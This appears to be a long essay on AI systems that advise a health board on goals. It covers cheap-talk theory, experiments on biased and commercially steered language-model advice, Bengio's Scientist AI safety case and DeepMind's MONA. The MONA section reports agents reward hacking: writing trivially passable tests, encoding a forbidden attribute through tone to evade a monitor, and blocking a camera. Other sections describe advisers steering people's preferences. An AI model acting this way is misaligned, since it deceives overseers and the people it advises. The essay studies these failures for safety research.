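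A board that knows its adviser leans towards waiting lists can allow for that bias. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener in this position can still learn. Economists call this kind of advice cheap talk, because the adviser gives up nothing by offering it and the listener can't verify it.

Let ω (omega) be the best share of the £20 million to spend on waiting lists, somewhere between 0 and 1. The adviser knows ω, while the board knows only that every value is equally likely. The adviser sends a message and the board then chooses a share, a. Their payoffs are

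board: −(a − ω)²

adviser: −(a − ω − b)²

The board does best when a equals ω, and the adviser does best when a equals ω + b, where b is the adviser's bias. If the best share for the board is 30% and b is 0.12, the adviser does best at 42%.

The board can't rely on an exact figure from the adviser. If the board believed whatever number it heard, the adviser would say 42% when the truth was 30%. A board that expected this would subtract 12 points, so the adviser would say 54% to leave the board believing 42%. Whatever correction the board makes, the adviser gains by exaggerating a little more.

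Vaguer advice can give the adviser a reason to tell the truth. Suppose it says only whether the best share is below or above 26%, and the board picks the middle of the range it is given, 13% for "below" and 63% for "above". When the truth is 20%, the adviser would like 32%, which is closer to 13% than to 63%, so it does best by truthfully saying "below". When the truth is 30%, it would like 42%, which is closer to 63%, so it truthfully says "above". Exaggerating would now raise the board's choice by 50 points, which is often more than the adviser wants. The line has to be at 26% because when the truth is 26%, the adviser wants 38%, halfway between the board's two choices.

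With more intervals, the adviser must be torn in the same way at every boundary, and this makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. Since the lengths have to add up to 1, N intervals fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The greatest number that fits is

N = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives 7 intervals at b = 0.01, 4 at 0.04, 3 at 0.08 and 2 at 0.12. Once b reaches 0.25 there is only one interval, and the advice tells the board nothing. The proof that such intervals exist contained some mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected, but the theorem stands.

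Even a small bias makes advice much less precise, mostly in the direction the adviser leans. At b = 0.01, the adviser wants only £200,000 more for waiting lists than the board should spend. Yet its highest message means only "above 74%", while its lowest means "below about 2%". A board therefore learns more when a biased adviser argues against the goal the adviser favours than when it argues for it.

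Vague advice also leads the board to a worse choice. At b = 0.12, the board typically misses the best share by about 19 points, compared with 12 if it let the adviser set the share.

### Language models as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested how eight language models act as the adviser. They told each model ω, b and the payoffs, and asked for a short message. In place of the board, they used a statistical program that learned what the messages implied about ω from many examples where it knew ω. They varied the bias and the wording of the instructions over 39,569 calls, and measured how much the messages revealed on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

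| Bias (b) | Most intervals possible | Information in theory | Information measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The measured figures leave out one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

The models revealed far more than the theory allows, because they were rarely vague. They worked out ω, added b and reported the total. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of ω + b. Telling the models to be honest, or to maximise their own payoff, made almost no difference. People who play this game in laboratories also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

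This constant exaggeration is milder than what Crawford and Sobel's model predicts, since a board can easily undo it. If the adviser always adds 12 points and says 42%, the board can work out that the best share is 30%. The models gained nothing by exaggerating, because the program corrected for it.

The stronger models could be vague. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The older, non-reasoning models never did. The stronger models may have recalled the textbook solution rather than worked it out.

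Being vague would not have helped the models in this game, though. The program had already learned what each message meant, so a model that revealed ω lost only b², and one that used intervals would have lost more. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results don't show what the models would do when being vague would help them.

An assigned bias is also easier to deal with than a learned one. The models' instructions gave the value of b, and the models added it. A bias from training has no stated value. It may be large for screening and small for care of the dying, and the developer may not know about it. To correct for it, a health board would need what the program had, a long series of similar decisions and, eventually, the right answer to each. But a board sets its goals perhaps once a year and never finds out what the best share was.

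Models trained by playing the game might behave more as the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents learned to play by trial and error, and the agents' messages tended to become less informative as the bias grew. These simulations are a better guide to how an adviser would behave if its training had rewarded it for steering the people it advises, although the agents were much simpler than a language model.

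### Steering without saying anything false

Crawford and Sobel treat the board's interests as fixed, but advice can also change what a board wants. Suppose training rewards a system for how satisfied boards are at the end of the year. The system could increase its reward by finding better ways to give boards what they want, or by getting them to want things that are easy to provide. If it opens every meeting with the latest waiting-list figures, members may come to care more about waiting lists. A year later, it could truthfully report that shorter lists are the board's top priority, even though its own briefings helped make them so.

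*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) raises the same concern about advertising. An accurate, balanced answer can still steer people towards what a company wants them to do, for instance by suggesting certain next steps. Over many conversations, such steering can also shift people's preferences.

There is less direct evidence that AI advice changes people's preferences than that it changes their choices. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, people whom the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book rather than take a dollar. When they learned which books had sponsors, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. They may have come to want the book, or they may never have had a strong preference.

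A system can also get a person's preferences wrong by asking the wrong question. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), a language model asked each simulated shopper one question, and a second system, which was not told which product had a sponsor, then recommended one of two products. In one example, the choice is between a comfortable pair of headphones and a rival pair that is better in another respect, but the first model asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the rival's strength, which the question omits, can truthfully answer "comfort" and be recommended the wrong pair.

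When the model asked shoppers a neutral question, it recommended the sponsored product in 40% of the 40 cases. When Li told it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, that rose to 70%. Twelve shoppers got a worse result and none got a better one. Another AI model checked 20 of these conversations and found every final recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said.

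The health authority could have the same problem with two systems. If the executor asks members whether they care more about waiting times or hospital parking, almost all will say waiting times. A separate adviser that receives only those answers will recommend shorter waiting lists, because it has no information about what the members think about inequality. To avoid this, the adviser has to ask its own questions.

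Li also tried a milder instruction, telling the model that the platform would benefit from one product but that the model should stay helpful. None of the recommendations changed. So merely telling a model about a commercial interest may not affect its advice, at least in a small test with invented shoppers and near-identical products. The result is less reassuring about a provider that deliberately trains or instructs a model to sell.

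Disclosure doesn't seem to help much when a provider does this. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% of people chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% without the warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without a warning, fewer than one in four people noticed any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide that it was promoting books, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but only 14.6% noticed the bias. A health board that knows its adviser's provider charges for every booking may therefore still follow the advice too readily.

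Asking for advice in a different form may work better. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A short request from the user for a table removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve, except where the sponsored product was harmful. A board could likewise ask for a table that compares all its options on the same measures. This would probably help a board less than it helps buyers, who can look up prices and features, because the adviser would choose the board's measures and supply most of the forecasts.

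### Bias without a role in execution

More staff, data and computing power help with almost any goal, so rewarding an executor for reaching goals also indirectly rewards it for acquiring these resources. An executor trained this way might favour aims that come with bigger budgets or wider access to patient records. It might also favour aims that keep it in use indefinitely, such as maintaining short waiting lists, over aims that a health authority can finish, such as clearing a backlog.

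Models tend to recommend AI, which could look like evidence of such an interest. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for their top five fields of study, careers, investments and types of start-up. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and usually came first when it did. It was in nearly every list about studies and start-ups, but in only 41% of those about investments. This may partly be good advice, since nobody knows how often AI ought to appear.

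Salaries give a better test because the models' estimates can be compared with real figures. Using US government records, Trabelsi and colleagues matched jobs in AI with similar jobs outside it. The models overestimated salaries by 11% on average for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. The researchers then changed the ordinary job title to the AI one and kept the occupation, place, industry and year the same. The estimates rose by 10%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. The models also overestimated how many degrees AI courses award, by about 28% more than for other computing courses.

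These models favoured AI when answering questions about strangers' careers and salaries, even though they weren't going to carry anything out. A health authority that separated advice from execution would therefore still have this bias in its advice. Its adviser might overrate an AI screening programme compared with hiring more nurses, even if another system, or no AI at all, would run the programme. Choosing a different developer wouldn't help much, since all 11 models showed the same bias on both salaries and degrees.

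The most likely cause of a bias towards AI is the text that models learn from, which contains a lot of enthusiasm about AI. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that models also favour well-known brands over lesser-known ones. Models have nothing obvious to gain from favouring those brands, so familiarity may explain both biases.

Shared biases like these make it harder to tell how much of an executor's bias comes from acting. An executor may recommend shorter lists because training rewarded it for completed appointments, or because any similar model would recommend them. To separate the two causes, researchers could train two models in the same way, except that only one is also rewarded for carrying out the goals that boards adopt after hearing its advice. They could then ask both models the health board's question. Separating advice from execution could remove only the bias that accounts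 for the difference between their answers.

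## Training an adviser that has no stake in the outcome

In the simulation with thousands of health boards, the system learned to recommend easy goals because its score depended on what happened after it gave its advice. A developer could remove that cause of bias by changing what the system is rewarded for in training. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wants to build a system that only makes predictions and is never rewarded for their effects. Researchers at Google DeepMind have a less drastic method that still trains an agent to act but stops it from learning from later results.

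### Scientist AI

Bengio calls his design Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, compares it to a theoretical scientist who forms hypotheses about the world and uses them to work out how probable an answer is. The system would have no lasting goals and would only calculate probabilities. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio compared it to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without preferring any outcome. He had in mind uses such as helping scientists and checking what other AI systems propose to do, not advising on goals, but a health board could ask such a system for forecasts.

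To build it, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it had $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which sets out the design in three stages.

The first stage rewrites the training text. Suppose a company's press release says that its screening test saves lives. An ordinary language model learns to continue the press release, and so to write like a company selling tests. Scientist AI would instead get a record that this company made this claim on this date. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are recorded as facts. The system then has to explain why the company made the claim. It must always consider that the claim may be true, but the company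 might also just want to sell tests.

In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor learns to weigh such explanations. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement y given a context x and all the data D:

P(y | x, D)

Suppose the test starts with a 30% chance of working. If the company would praise a working test 95% of the time and a useless one 90% of the time, praise in its press release raises the chance only to 31%. If an independent trial would find a benefit 80% of the time for a working test and 5% of the time for a useless one, a positive trial raises the chance to 87%. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for every statement, so the Predictor approximates it. It can answer immediately, or a component called the Explainer can suggest possible explanations in plain language for the Predictor to evaluate and average over.

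The third stage is ordinary code, called the scaffold, which sends questions to the Predictor and controls how the answers are used. Before releasing an answer, it gets the Predictor's estimates of the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It compares the two on a log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 1.5%, the log-odds would rise by 0.41, so a threshold of 0.3 would block the answer and a threshold of 0.5 would allow it. The same check, called a guardrail, could block a risky action by an ordinary AI agent. In this design, any goals the whole system has should be in code that people can read.

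The safety case is theoretical and includes no experiments. It lists requirements for the first stage but gives no algorithm that meets them.

### Consequence invariance

The main rule for training the Predictor is that developers must not reward, penalise, rank or select a version of it because of what its answers cause, or because of what they expect or want its answers to cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes, and also deploying ten versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best. If a version told the board that its screening programme would fail, and the board cancelled the programme as a result, that version would look very accurate. Developers may still record what happened and use the record as ordinary data in a later training run.

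Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let σ (sigma) be a way of shuffling possible futures. It matches every possible world one-to-one with another, leaves the past as it was, and preserves the prior, which is how probable everything was before the data came in. If y is a statement about the future, σy is the statement that takes its place after the shuffle. For a predictor Q, let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the shuffled one. Then, if the following hold for every such shuffle,

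a predictor is consequence-invariant: Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

a training objective J is consequence-invariant: J(Q) = J(σQ)

a training process is consequence-invariant: it is as likely to move from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has this property. A half-trained predictor usually won't, because its mistakes will be lopsided, so the researchers require the property only of the objective and the process.

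The paper's example is a number that goes up or down by one at each step, where a forecast of "up" makes "up" more likely. A predictor that steered the number towards 5 would forecast "up" below 5 and "down" above it. Swapping up and down throughout a future gives another future that was just as probable beforehand. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat the two alike, so it must pull towards −5 as strongly as towards 5, and can't steer to 5 from everywhere. It could still steer to 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged.

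So the formal property protects against steering only where such symmetries exist, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how many there are in realistic cases. A future with short waiting lists isn't the mirror image of one with good screening, so the property may do little to rule out a preference between them. The plain rule probably matters more for goal advice, because it would remove any reward for steering a board towards an easy goal.

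### The safety case

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The argument that this is very unlikely starts from the claim that serious harm needs many coordinated errors, because one bad forecast is rarely enough. To help an AI agent escape human control, for instance, the Predictor would have to repeatedly give the guardrail wrong answers, rating dangerous steps as safe, and all these answers would have to be consistent with each other.

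The next claim is that predictors with this pattern of errors are rare, even among predictors that are equally inaccurate overall. There are a huge number of ways to be wrong, and most of them don't help any particular plan. Finally, training has no reason to seek out the dangerous ones, because nothing in it rewards consequences. The result is a bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

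Here R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of accuracy before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

Bengio and colleagues use an imaginary mental-health chatbot to suggest how small R could be. The chatbot can do severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

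But how small R is depends heavily on how correlated the errors are. If one false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%. Bengio and colleagues expect that a belief with such wide effects would conflict with other evidence and make the predictor less accurate, which training would penalise. That seems plausible for a belief this crude, but less so for a subtle one.

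The problem is bigger for goal advice, because a bias towards waiting lists doesn't need a complicated pattern. The language models that played the cheap-talk game added the same bias to every report. The rarity argument is designed for catastrophes, and it gives a health board little assurance about a small, steady bias. The board would have to rely on there being no reward for bias.

The case also assumes that nobody chooses the data or the prior to steer what the Predictor does, and that the Predictor understands statements the way people mean them. A perfect predictor behind its guardrail must also be safe over the whole time people use it. This doesn't follow from each answer being safe, because many small risks can add up. Finally, C and R must be small, although nobody can calculate either directly. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors at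 the same level of accuracy, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

Bengio and colleagues exclude from their argument honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. They also exclude misuse, malicious queries, groups of interacting predictors, and larger agents that contain the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. A health board should worry most about honest mistakes, because a predictor with very little data on care for the dying could be badly wrong about it even with no stake in the matter. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider system that adds independent verification and controls on what the AI may do.

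Rewriting the training text might reduce some biases unrelated to taking actions, though nobody has tested this. Language models overestimate salaries in AI jobs, probably because their training text is so enthusiastic about AI. Scientist AI would have to treat the enthusiastic passages as claims people made and weigh them against salary records.

### Objections

Bengio accepts that the network could hold knowledge it never reports, but he argues that with enough data and computing power, people could still trust the system when it is confident. When it was unsure whether an action was harmful, the guardrail would block the action. Asked which part of the plan might be hardest, he said he couldn't rule out that the meanings of statements would drift inside the system, so that "harm" might no longer mean what people mean by it. He suggested testing for this.

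One commenter on a forum summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought the proposal drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems, since an AI that grades chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays the moves it grades highest. The commenter also pointed out that several theories of the world may fit the data equally well, which leaves a very capable system some freedom to choose its answers, perhaps without anyone noticing.

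Another commenter partly defended the approach, arguing that the risk of creating a dangerous agent grows with how much training rewards distant outcomes. In this view, a system rewarded for years based on a company's share price would almost certainly become a powerful agent, while one that scores well only by giving correct answers is much less likely to. The critic agreed that the risk was a matter of degree and that the direction was promising, but expected the safeguards to fail against superhuman AI. A further comment raised the possibility that a predictor needs more computing power than an agent to reach the same ability, and that the extra power could bring back some of the agency.

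Some commenters also argued that an oracle becomes an agent once people act on its advice. The defender replied that a dangerous agent chooses its words for their effect, so what it says depends on how the listener will respond. A truthful oracle gives the same answer whatever the listener plans to do with it. Crawford and Sobel's biased adviser exaggerates because its answer does depend on the listener's response.

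Cost and timing are more practical problems. In an interview recorded in April 2026 with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that Scientist AI could reuse most of the data and techniques behind today's models. But training one from scratch at the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero hoped to raise hundreds of millions. Critics say Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio answered that even a 1% chance of catastrophe makes the attempt worthwhile, though success isn't guaranteed. That is a good reason to fund the research, but a health authority still can't know whether it will ever be able to buy such an adviser.

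Retraining an existing language model would be cheaper, but it would break the rule that the Predictor learns only from rewritten text. Bengio and colleagues therefore see it as a way to test the idea, not as the finished system.

Companies mostly want agents, and in the same interview Bengio claimed that the Predictor can become one. The scaffold would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and could then take the action most likely to achieve both. He said the same kind of mathematics would give the same kind of guarantee. But the July safety case doesn't cover such agents, and LawZero describes them as current research.

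If this works, one Predictor could give the health board its forecasts and also choose which patients to book. The goal would be in the scaffold, where the board could read it, so it would still be somewhat separate from the forecasting. However, a program that searches thousands of actions for the highest score will tend to find those the Predictor overrates. Small, unintended errors could therefore do more damage in such a search than when a board asks a few questions.

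### MONA

Google DeepMind's method keeps reinforcement learning and changes which results count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", were trying to stop agents from earning high rewards through long plans that people don't understand. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action at step i gets credit for every reward from then until the last step, T:

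rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

(Developers often give later rewards less weight.) Under MONA, the action gets credit only for

rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. The overseer, who could be a person or another AI model, makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training gives such an agent no incentive to control what happens at later steps. It still has an incentive to influence the approval.

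If a developer used MONA for a system that both advises health boards and runs their bookings, training would reward the advice based on the approval it received when the system gave it, with no further reward if the board met its target at the end of the year. The two jobs would be separated in training rather than split between two systems.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial environments. The first is the closest to goal advice, because the agent helps to set the standard that it then has to meet. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that were very easy to pass, for instance by giving them all the same right answer, and then wrote bad code that passed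 them. The agent trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on thorough tests it never saw.

In the second environment, the agent rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them based on the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent signalled nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA agent got about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

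The third was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned several steps ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in, which doubled their reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. A longer planning horizon helped agents when the overseer's approval was unreliable, but it also made cheating more likely.

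The two language-model experiments gave both kinds of agent the same feedback, so the difference between them came from how far back each reward counted. But the tasks were all tiny. Those with language models had only two steps, which is far simpler than running a health service for a year.

The approval must also stay independent of results. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from each rewritten application, and the agent again learned to hide nationality. Rating a health adviser by the following year's waiting lists, or by a simulation of them, would probably bring back its bias in the same way.

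A very good forecaster could cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer asked a prediction market how much to approve of an application's wording. The traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect it to lead to a high score, and bid the approval up. A Scientist AI that forecast whether each piece of advice would lead to the target being met could likewise end up rewarding advice that favours easy targets. LawZero's rule against rewarding a predictor for expected consequences prevents this in the Predictor, but not in other systems that learn from its forecasts.

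MONA also reduces performance somewhat. Almost by definition, an agent trained with it earns less of the measured reward than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, experts mistook its brilliant 37th move in the second game for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent would struggle to learn such a move under MONA, because the overseer wouldn't approve of it. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring was enough.

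A more serious weakness for goal advice is that MONA doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as flattery, and advice is often a single step. If the reward is the board's approval, the adviser may learn to recommend whatever the board already likes. MONA would remove the incentive to steer boards towards easy goals but could leave an incentive to please them, so the overseer would need to be able to tell good goals from goals the board merely likes.

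### Whether a forecast can be advice on goals

If LawZero succeeds, the health board could use a predictor with no stake in the outcome to forecast what £20 million would do for waiting lists, for screening and for the poorest districts. But people who agree on every forecast can want different goals, so the board would still have to rank the goals itself.

Asking the predictor directly which aim matters most wouldn't help much more. Scientist AI would record "equality matters more than waiting times" as something a person said, just as it would record "Red is the best color", an example in the safety case. If some moral claims are true, Bengio and colleagues write, the system is no more guaranteed to discover them than human scientists are. Their argument for its accuracy covers only claims that are definitely true or false.

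A forecast of what the board would endorse after a year's study comes closer to goal advice. This is a claim about people, and a predictor could put the chance that the board would choose screening at, say, 80%. If the board already thinks it should aim for whatever it would endorse after study, the forecast gives it a reason to choose screening. This is conditional goal advice, much like that of Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser.

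However, someone has to decide what the year's study would consist of. Members who spent it visiting hospices might come to favour care for the dying, while members who spent it with health economists might favour screening. The predictor could correctly forecast a 35% chance of a vote for screening after the first kind of study and an 80% chance after the second, so choosing what the board studies is part of choosing the goal. The forecasts would also be hard to check, because hardly any board will actually do the year's study.

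Whoever picks the questions has influence too, as in Li's shopping experiment. A company that sells booking software could get slanted advice from an unbiased predictor by asking it ten questions about waiting times and none about inequality. The board should therefore write its own questions, or at least read the ones in the scaffold.

Even the guardrail needs a value judgement, because someone has to define the harm it should prevent. Bengio and colleagues say that people should decide this, but they call it a very difficult question and don't resolve it. In his talk, Bengio said that it should be a social choice, hopefully in a democracy. Most people would agree that an AI escaping human oversight is a harm, but a health board would find less agreement about harm in its own work. If "harm" means more people dying while they wait for an operation, the guardrail may block a plan to move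 money from operations to screening. If it means a wider gap in life expectancy between districts, the guardrail may block the cheapest way to shorten waiting lists. Either definition puts one of the board's aims above another, and members may not notice because the definition looks like a safety setting.

The guardrail also treats saying nothing as the safe option, but in a hospital, withholding a good plan can lead to deaths. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis.

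### Forecasts that change what happens

The hardest case for a disinterested adviser is a forecast that affects whether it comes true. Suppose the board asks how likely a new screening programme is to meet its target, and will publish the answer. If the adviser says 80%, nurses apply for the jobs, patients turn up, and the programme has an 80% chance. If it says 20%, few people bother and the chance is 20%, so either forecast would be honest and accurate.

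Bengio and colleagues require a forecast q to remain correct once people have heard it:

q = Q(success | the system announces q)

Here 20% and 80% both pass, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. The safety case leaves the choice to the scaffold instead of the Predictor, and the scaffold has to use an explicit criterion that people have audited, such as the lower predicted chance of harm. But announcing 80% helps the programme succeed and announcing 20% helps it fail, so whoever wrote the criterion has made a decision about goals. The commenter who said that a truthful oracle's answers don't depend on how people will respond had explicitly excluded this case.

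Sometimes no forecast passes. For example, any forecast below a 50% chance of long queues at a clinic might encourage so many patients to come that the real chance rises to 80%, while any forecast of 50% or more might keep so many away that the chance drops to 20%. The scaffold's best option is then to announce 50%, which is wrong by 30 percentage points.

The 2025 proposal was instead to make predictions about an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist or doesn't affect anything. This gives a single answer, and the system can't use the forecast to steer the world it describes. One forum critic thought the method would fail if AI systems colluded. A simpler problem is that the board has to run its programme in the real world, where people have heard the forecast.

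A forecast of what people would endorse is especially likely to change what they endorse. If members hear that they would probably favour screening after a year's study, they may skip the study, or treat everything they come across as support for screening. If the adviser had said inequality instead, they might have come to favour that. Even if the forecast proved accurate, the board would have learned very little about its own values.

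The imagined world suits this kind of forecast better, because the board wants to know what it would conclude if no machine had told it the answer. The board could request the forecast and keep it sealed until members had debated the question and taken a first vote. If the forecast differed from the vote, members could ask the system for its reasons and decide whether to reconsider.

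## Separation of powers and what it requires

Bengio's team and Google DeepMind both try to give an AI system better motives, whereas constitutional theorists mostly take motives as given. They assume that officials will be about as selfish as everyone else, and ask how to divide power among them so that their selfishness does less damage. As Madison wrote in *The Federalist 51* (1788), "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." People who want to separate AI systems often borrow from this tradition, but separation of powers requires much more than giving two systems different jobs.

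### Montesquieu and Madison

The French judge and writer Montesquieu set out the classic argument for separating powers in *On the Spirit of the Laws* (1748). Experience shows that everyone with power tends to abuse it, he writes, so "power should be a check to power". He names three powers: making laws, carrying out public decisions, and judging crimes and disputes. If one person or body both makes the laws and executes them, he argues, there can be no liberty, because people will fear that it will make tyrannical laws in order to "execute them in a tyrannical manner". For example, a king who wants a rival's land could make a law that lets him take it, then enforce that law himself. If he needed a parliament to pass the law, he would have to persuade people who wouldn't get any of the land.

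An AI system that both advises and executes is in a position similar to the king's, although the health board can still say no.

Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, calls Montesquieu's justifications for separating powers mostly tautologies and offers two better ones. The first is that lawmaking, judging and administration are different jobs, each with its own standards, and people do them worse when they combine them. The second is that governing in stages treats people with more respect. Before officials do anything to a particular person, a legislature must have made a general rule and a court must have found that the rule covers what that person did.

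Critics of the US constitution said that it mixed the three powers. James Madison, one of its main drafters, agreed in *Federalist, no. 47* that putting all of them in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", but replied that the critics had misread Montesquieu. Montesquieu admired the British constitution, under which the king could veto any law and appointed the judges, although he couldn't make a law alone or try a case himself. Madison inferred that Montesquieu would let the branches have some part in each other's work, as long as no one who held the whole power of one branch also held the whole power of another.

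Madison then went through the state constitutions and found none that kept the branches fully apart. Maryland's constitution said the powers should be "forever separate and distinct" but had the legislature appoint the governor. New Jersey's governor sat on the highest court and presided over one house of the legislature, where he could break ties.

A week later, in *The Federalist 51*, Madison explained how to keep the branches apart. Each branch needs "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the other branches, and should not depend on those branches for their pay. Above all, the people who run each branch need both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. As Madison put it, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who wants to stay important will defend the Senate's powers, which benefits the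 public even if his motive is selfish.

### Pure separation, and checks and balances

The phrase "separation of powers" covers two doctrines. Under pure separation, each branch does one job, keeps out of the others' jobs and shares no staff with them. Vile (1998), in *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*, calls the checks in such a system negative, because the branches restrain each other only by existing as potential opponents. The doctrine of checks and balances adds positive controls by giving each branch a small part in the others' work. *The Classic Concept* describes how the US Constitution does this. The president can veto a bill, Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, the Senate must consent to treaties, and Congress can impeach the president. Levin, in *The Separation of Powers*, stresses that this mixing has to stay marginal, and that each branch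 should have enough of a role in the others' work to defend itself but no substantial share of that work.

According to Vile (1998), in *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, pure separation of powers has never on its own provided the basis for an effective and stable political system. His extreme cases are Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 and France's of 1791. The French constitution lasted less than a year, although a war and a king whom few people trusted contributed greatly to its failure.

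Splitting an AI adviser from an AI executor is a form of pure separation, because each does one job and neither has any power over the other.

Splitting the adviser from the executor is also an incomplete separation of powers. Sunstein (2025), in *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It*, points out that "the" separation of powers is really six separations, since each of three branches must keep out of the work of the other two. Advice, authorisation and execution would likewise give six rules. The split supplies only two of them: the adviser may not execute, and the executor may not give goal advice. It leaves out the rules that probably matter most to a health board, which bar both systems from authorising anything. Without those rules, the executor could change its own target even if the two systems were completely separate.

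### Politics and administration

The separation of politics from administration is a closer precedent than the three branches of government. Woodrow Wilson, a political scientist who later became US president, argued for it in his 1887 essay *The Study of Administration*. American parties still gave many government jobs to their supporters, and Wilson wanted a professional civil service. He argued that administration was a kind of business, which politics should direct but not meddle in. A democracy could therefore borrow the methods of European monarchies without adopting their aims, which Wilson compared to learning how to sharpen a knife from a murderer without sharing his intent to kill.

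Frank Goodnow developed the idea in *Politics and Administration* (1900). He wrote that government has two functions, expressing the will of the state and executing it, but he didn't think each could go to a wholly separate body. A law has no effect if officials ignore it, so whoever expresses the public will needs some control over whoever executes it. Vile describes the result as a new separation of powers, between the political branches and the bureaucracy. Central banks follow this division when they set interest rates to meet an inflation target chosen by politicians. So does a health board that votes for shorter waiting lists and leaves the bookings to software.

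Herbert Simon thought that Goodnow had drawn the line in the wrong place, because administrators make policy all the time. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he instead divided the premises of a decision into factual ones, which evidence can test, and value ones, which it cannot. Nearly every decision needs both. A rule that puts cataract operations before hip repairs, for example, rests on a forecast of how fast the waiting list will shrink and a judgement that a short list matters more than some patients' pain. Simon wanted elected bodies to settle the disputed value premises as far as they could, and administrators to answer to them for the rest. His distinction is almost the same as the one drawn by asking whether two principals who agree on every forecast could still want different things.

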